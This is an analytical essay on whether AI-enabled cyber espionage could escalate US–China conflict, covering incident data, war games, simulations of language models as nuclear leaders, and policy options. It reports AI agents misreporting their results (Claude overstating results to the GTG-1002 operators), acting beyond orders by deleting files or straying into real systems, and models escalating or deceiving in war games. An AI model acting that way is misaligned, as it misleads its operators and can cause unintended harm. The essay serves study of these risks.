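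The figures may still understate escalation because public datasets don't include secret counterattacks, and the table leaves out sanctions and criminal charges. Researchers also lack a common standard for measuring escalation. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) points out that they rarely use reproducible rules and often rely on the number or severity of incidents instead. Counting incidents could make a hundred trivial intrusions look like more escalation than one attack on a power station.

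It is also unclear why states held back. Valeriano and Maness argue that governments fear military retaliation for extreme attacks. In a discussion of their book published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and security scholars, Jon Lindsay found this part of their theory inconsistent. If states hold back because serious attacks are difficult, AI may remove that restraint by making them easier, but it may change little if the reason is fear of the response.

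Valeriano and Jensen warned that American policy could break the pattern. In 2018 President Trump gave the military more freedom to launch cyber operations, replacing a system in which several agencies had to weigh the risks first. Eight years later, no known American cyber operation has led to war with Russia or China, so the strongest form of the warning has not come true. Michael Ellis has promised "more aggressive operations", which would extend the same policy to the CIA.

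### War games and a survey experiment

From 2011 to 2016 the US Naval War College ran a yearly war game in which officials, officers and outside experts managed a crisis. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider examined all six games. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun, because they feared that earlier use would make the crisis worse. When the other side hacked them, they were reluctant to answer with military force.

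Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer later ran a more controlled game with 580 players. Each team faced a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable, some had both and some had neither. Fear of being hacked did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first. But teams with the cyber weapon were more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces, because they trusted the weapon to work. Some vulnerable teams gave commanders advance authority to launch or automated more of the process.

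This result complicates Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma, in which the main danger is the victim's fear, because the attacker's confidence was more dangerous in the game. AI could make attackers more confident by finding more ways into enemy networks. That confidence could be misplaced if the model overstates its results, as Claude did for GTG-1002.

In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Schneider gave Americans descriptions of attacks on the United States, varying whether the enemy used hacking, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons. Respondents were significantly less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the attacks were about equally serious. Kreps and Schneider compare this difference to a firebreak, a strip of cleared land that stops a fire from spreading.

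If a cyberattack that does real damage produces less demand for retaliation than a bomb, data theft should produce even less. This is an inference, since the experiment was about attacks rather than spying. Its respondents had no part in a real decision and were not watching their own hospitals fail, and none were Chinese citizens. The experiment also cannot show whether people would react differently if they learned that an AI agent had acted without orders.

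### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries, and the first prominent experiments appeared in 2024. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as leaders who could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, but peaceful actions were more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis and found the models more aggressive in some respects.

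Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and notified only that model.

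Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Only one model chose it deliberately, though two of GPT-5.2's choices became all-out war by accident. No model made a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, Claude was close to winning with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had a fairly accurate record of GPT-5.2's past behaviour, but that record misled it about the next move.

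The rules may explain some of the violence. Models gained by taking territory, nearly every game ended in a knockout, and one side's leader was described as risk-tolerant. A model playing to win such a game has little reason to surrender. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadlines may not account for all the change.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked simpler questions on a much larger scale. Two specialists wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises. The researchers varied which country was deciding and, in the crisis scenarios, whether the text stressed a threat to that country's survival. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

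In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since some countries do have more aggressive nuclear policies.

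The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Two officials might therefore ask the same question and only one of them see a nuclear threat among the recommendations.

Payne's models used nuclear weapons far more often than those in the larger study by Jensen and colleagues. One likely reason is that Payne's models faced an opponent who kept escalating, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked theirs for a single decision. The larger study also has no human answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that few studies have yet systematically compared models and people in realistic political simulations.

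These experiments are relevant only where AI advises leaders or makes decisions itself. An agent that copies files from a ministry does not choose how that country's government responds. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence such a decision by summarising an intrusion, estimating who was behind it or drafting a list of responses. This possibility is more relevant than it was in 2024 because the CIA plans to use AI to draft key judgements.

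### Could AI change the pattern?

Most of the evidence on restraint comes from hacking that people did by hand. The older dataset contains 272 operations, an average of 16 a year, although each could include thousands of separate incidents. AI could greatly increase the number of operations.

If each operation had a one in 1,000 chance of provoking a serious military response, the chance of at least one such response in a year would be under 2 per cent with 16 operations and 80 per cent with 1,600. But this assumes that every operation carries the same independent risk, which is unlikely. Governments tend to treat a wave of break-ins as one campaign, as Microsoft did with the ConnectWise attacks. Most targets would also be too minor to fight over. More intrusions raise the danger mainly by making it more likely that one of them reaches something vital.

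AI agents may also do things that nobody ordered. An agent told to collect documents from an electricity company might delete files to avoid detection and accidentally shut down equipment. The company's government would see this as sabotage, and if Beijing or Washington said its software had gone wrong, that might sound like an excuse. In Payne's simulated accidents, too, only the side responsible knows that the action was unintended.

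Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect AI to shorten the time available for decisions and make it harder for states to disown what their proxies do. Great powers have often avoided direct conflict by pretending not to control a local ally, which gave both sides a way to back down. That pretence might be less believable if the ally uses autonomous systems supplied by the great power.

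For hacking, the effect could be the opposite. Artex is publicly available, and criminals and several governments use it, so a state can more easily deny an intrusion. Operators can also keep people in charge of the dangerous steps, as GTG-1002's operators did by approving attacks and access to sensitive systems. A service that wants to stay hidden also has reason to prevent an agent from breaking things. However, such limits do not always work. During tests in the summer of 2026, several companies' models strayed into real systems.

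Access for sabotage is a third concern, because an intruder who can copy files can often also destroy them. In 2023 and 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered communications, energy, transport and water systems in the United States. The agencies believed the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt these systems in a future conflict. The government responded by issuing warnings and removing the hackers' software from hundreds of routers, but it did not use force.

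That response supports Lindsay's view that governments can tolerate a good deal of hidden access. But no war was under way at the time. If officials made the same discovery during a blockade of Taiwan, they would have less time to investigate and more reason to expect the sabotage to begin. Given the speed of the Artex intrusions, AI might leave them even less time.

### The search for hidden nuclear forces

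Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked. States protect that ability by hiding missiles on submarines and on lorries that can be moved around. AI might help find them by comparing huge numbers of satellite images, radar signals and underwater recordings. A state that feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack might keep them ready to launch at short notice, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

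Katzke and Futerman point out that in a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union recognised the importance of hidden forces. The two governments agreed to prioritise "highly survivable systems", so that neither would have an incentive to strike first. Chinese strategists have a similar idea, which they call asymmetric strategic stability. China has fewer warheads than the United States, but considers the relationship stable as long as each country remains vulnerable to the other.

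An attacker would need to find nearly all of a country's missiles, because each one that survived could destroy a city. Suppose the country has 100 mobile missile launchers and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average ten would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about one in 38,000. At 99 per cent, one launcher would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would still be only 37 per cent.

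This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will soon make a first strike attractive, but it depends on each launcher escaping or failing to escape independently of the others. A spy who stole the plan for where the launchers would go could expose many at once. This is one way espionage could weaken deterrence more than better satellite images could, and it is why an intrusion into a nuclear command network would be especially alarming.

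The defender can respond with decoys and random movement, as Fearon suggested, or by building more missiles. It may do so even if AI can't detect its submarines, because no government would let a rival inspect its submarines to find out. If China builds more missiles because it fears American AI, the United States may treat the build-up as a sign of hostile intentions, so AI could contribute to a nuclear arms race even if it never locates a submarine.

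### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

The US government's known responses to Chinese hacking and copying in 2026 were domain seizures, legal accusations, public advisories and limits on access to American chips. China issued denials, made accusations of its own and threatened to use its Counter-Espionage Law.

None of these responses involved military force or acknowledged sabotage, but Ellis's new private-sector targets and the CIA's unit for briefing AI companies both extend intelligence work into commerce. This modest escalation in scope is easier to document than any rise in violence. Either government may also have retaliated in secret. The older American practice of waiting in a rival's network and then disrupting a particular operation would probably leave no public record for years.

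Talks have produced little restraint on spying. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. Chinese hacking of American firms appeared to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement never covered spying for national security, an exception that is hard to apply to AI because both governments now treat commercial models as a national security matter.

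In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment addresses one of the worst possible outcomes, but neither side can easily verify it, and it does not limit the use of AI to advise leaders or find missiles. The Chengdu talks on distillation in July 2026 produced no concrete commitments.

Negotiators could start from the Chinese embassy's call for shared rules on AI and cyber security. The two governments might agree to keep AI agents out of nuclear command systems and to tell each other quickly if one got out of control. This is more plausible than a ban on espionage, which neither side would obey. Each government has a selfish reason to want these rules, because an accident could start a war that neither had planned.

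### What the absence of war can and cannot prove

None of the 272 operations in the older dataset started a war between the states involved. If they were independent and equally risky, we could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of war was below about 1.1 per cent per operation. At 16 operations a year, that still allows for a yearly risk of up to 16 per cent. The true risk is probably much lower, but 17 years is too short a record to prove it.

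The record of espionage with AI agents is far shorter and begins only with the Claude Code campaign of September 2025. If there had been ten independent campaigns by now and none had led to war, the same calculation would only rule out a risk of war above 26 per cent per campaign. Nobody believes the risk is nearly that high, but that judgement rests on experience with ordinary hacking, on war games and on governments' evident reluctance to fight over stolen data.

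The events of 2026 count against one version of the claim, that AI espionage leads quickly and almost automatically to a military response. Hackers reached systems used by the CIA and the FBI, and officials suspected China, but weeks later the US government had still not made a formal accusation. Uncertainty about who was responsible may have helped keep the peace by giving officials a reason to wait.

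Waiting was also easy because the breaches did not come during a military crisis. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk of war between the great powers was high during the Cold War, and that governments managed it, sometimes only narrowly. They could talk to each other, had hours to decide and knew roughly what would provoke a nuclear response. Some of those arrangements came only after a near-disaster. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.
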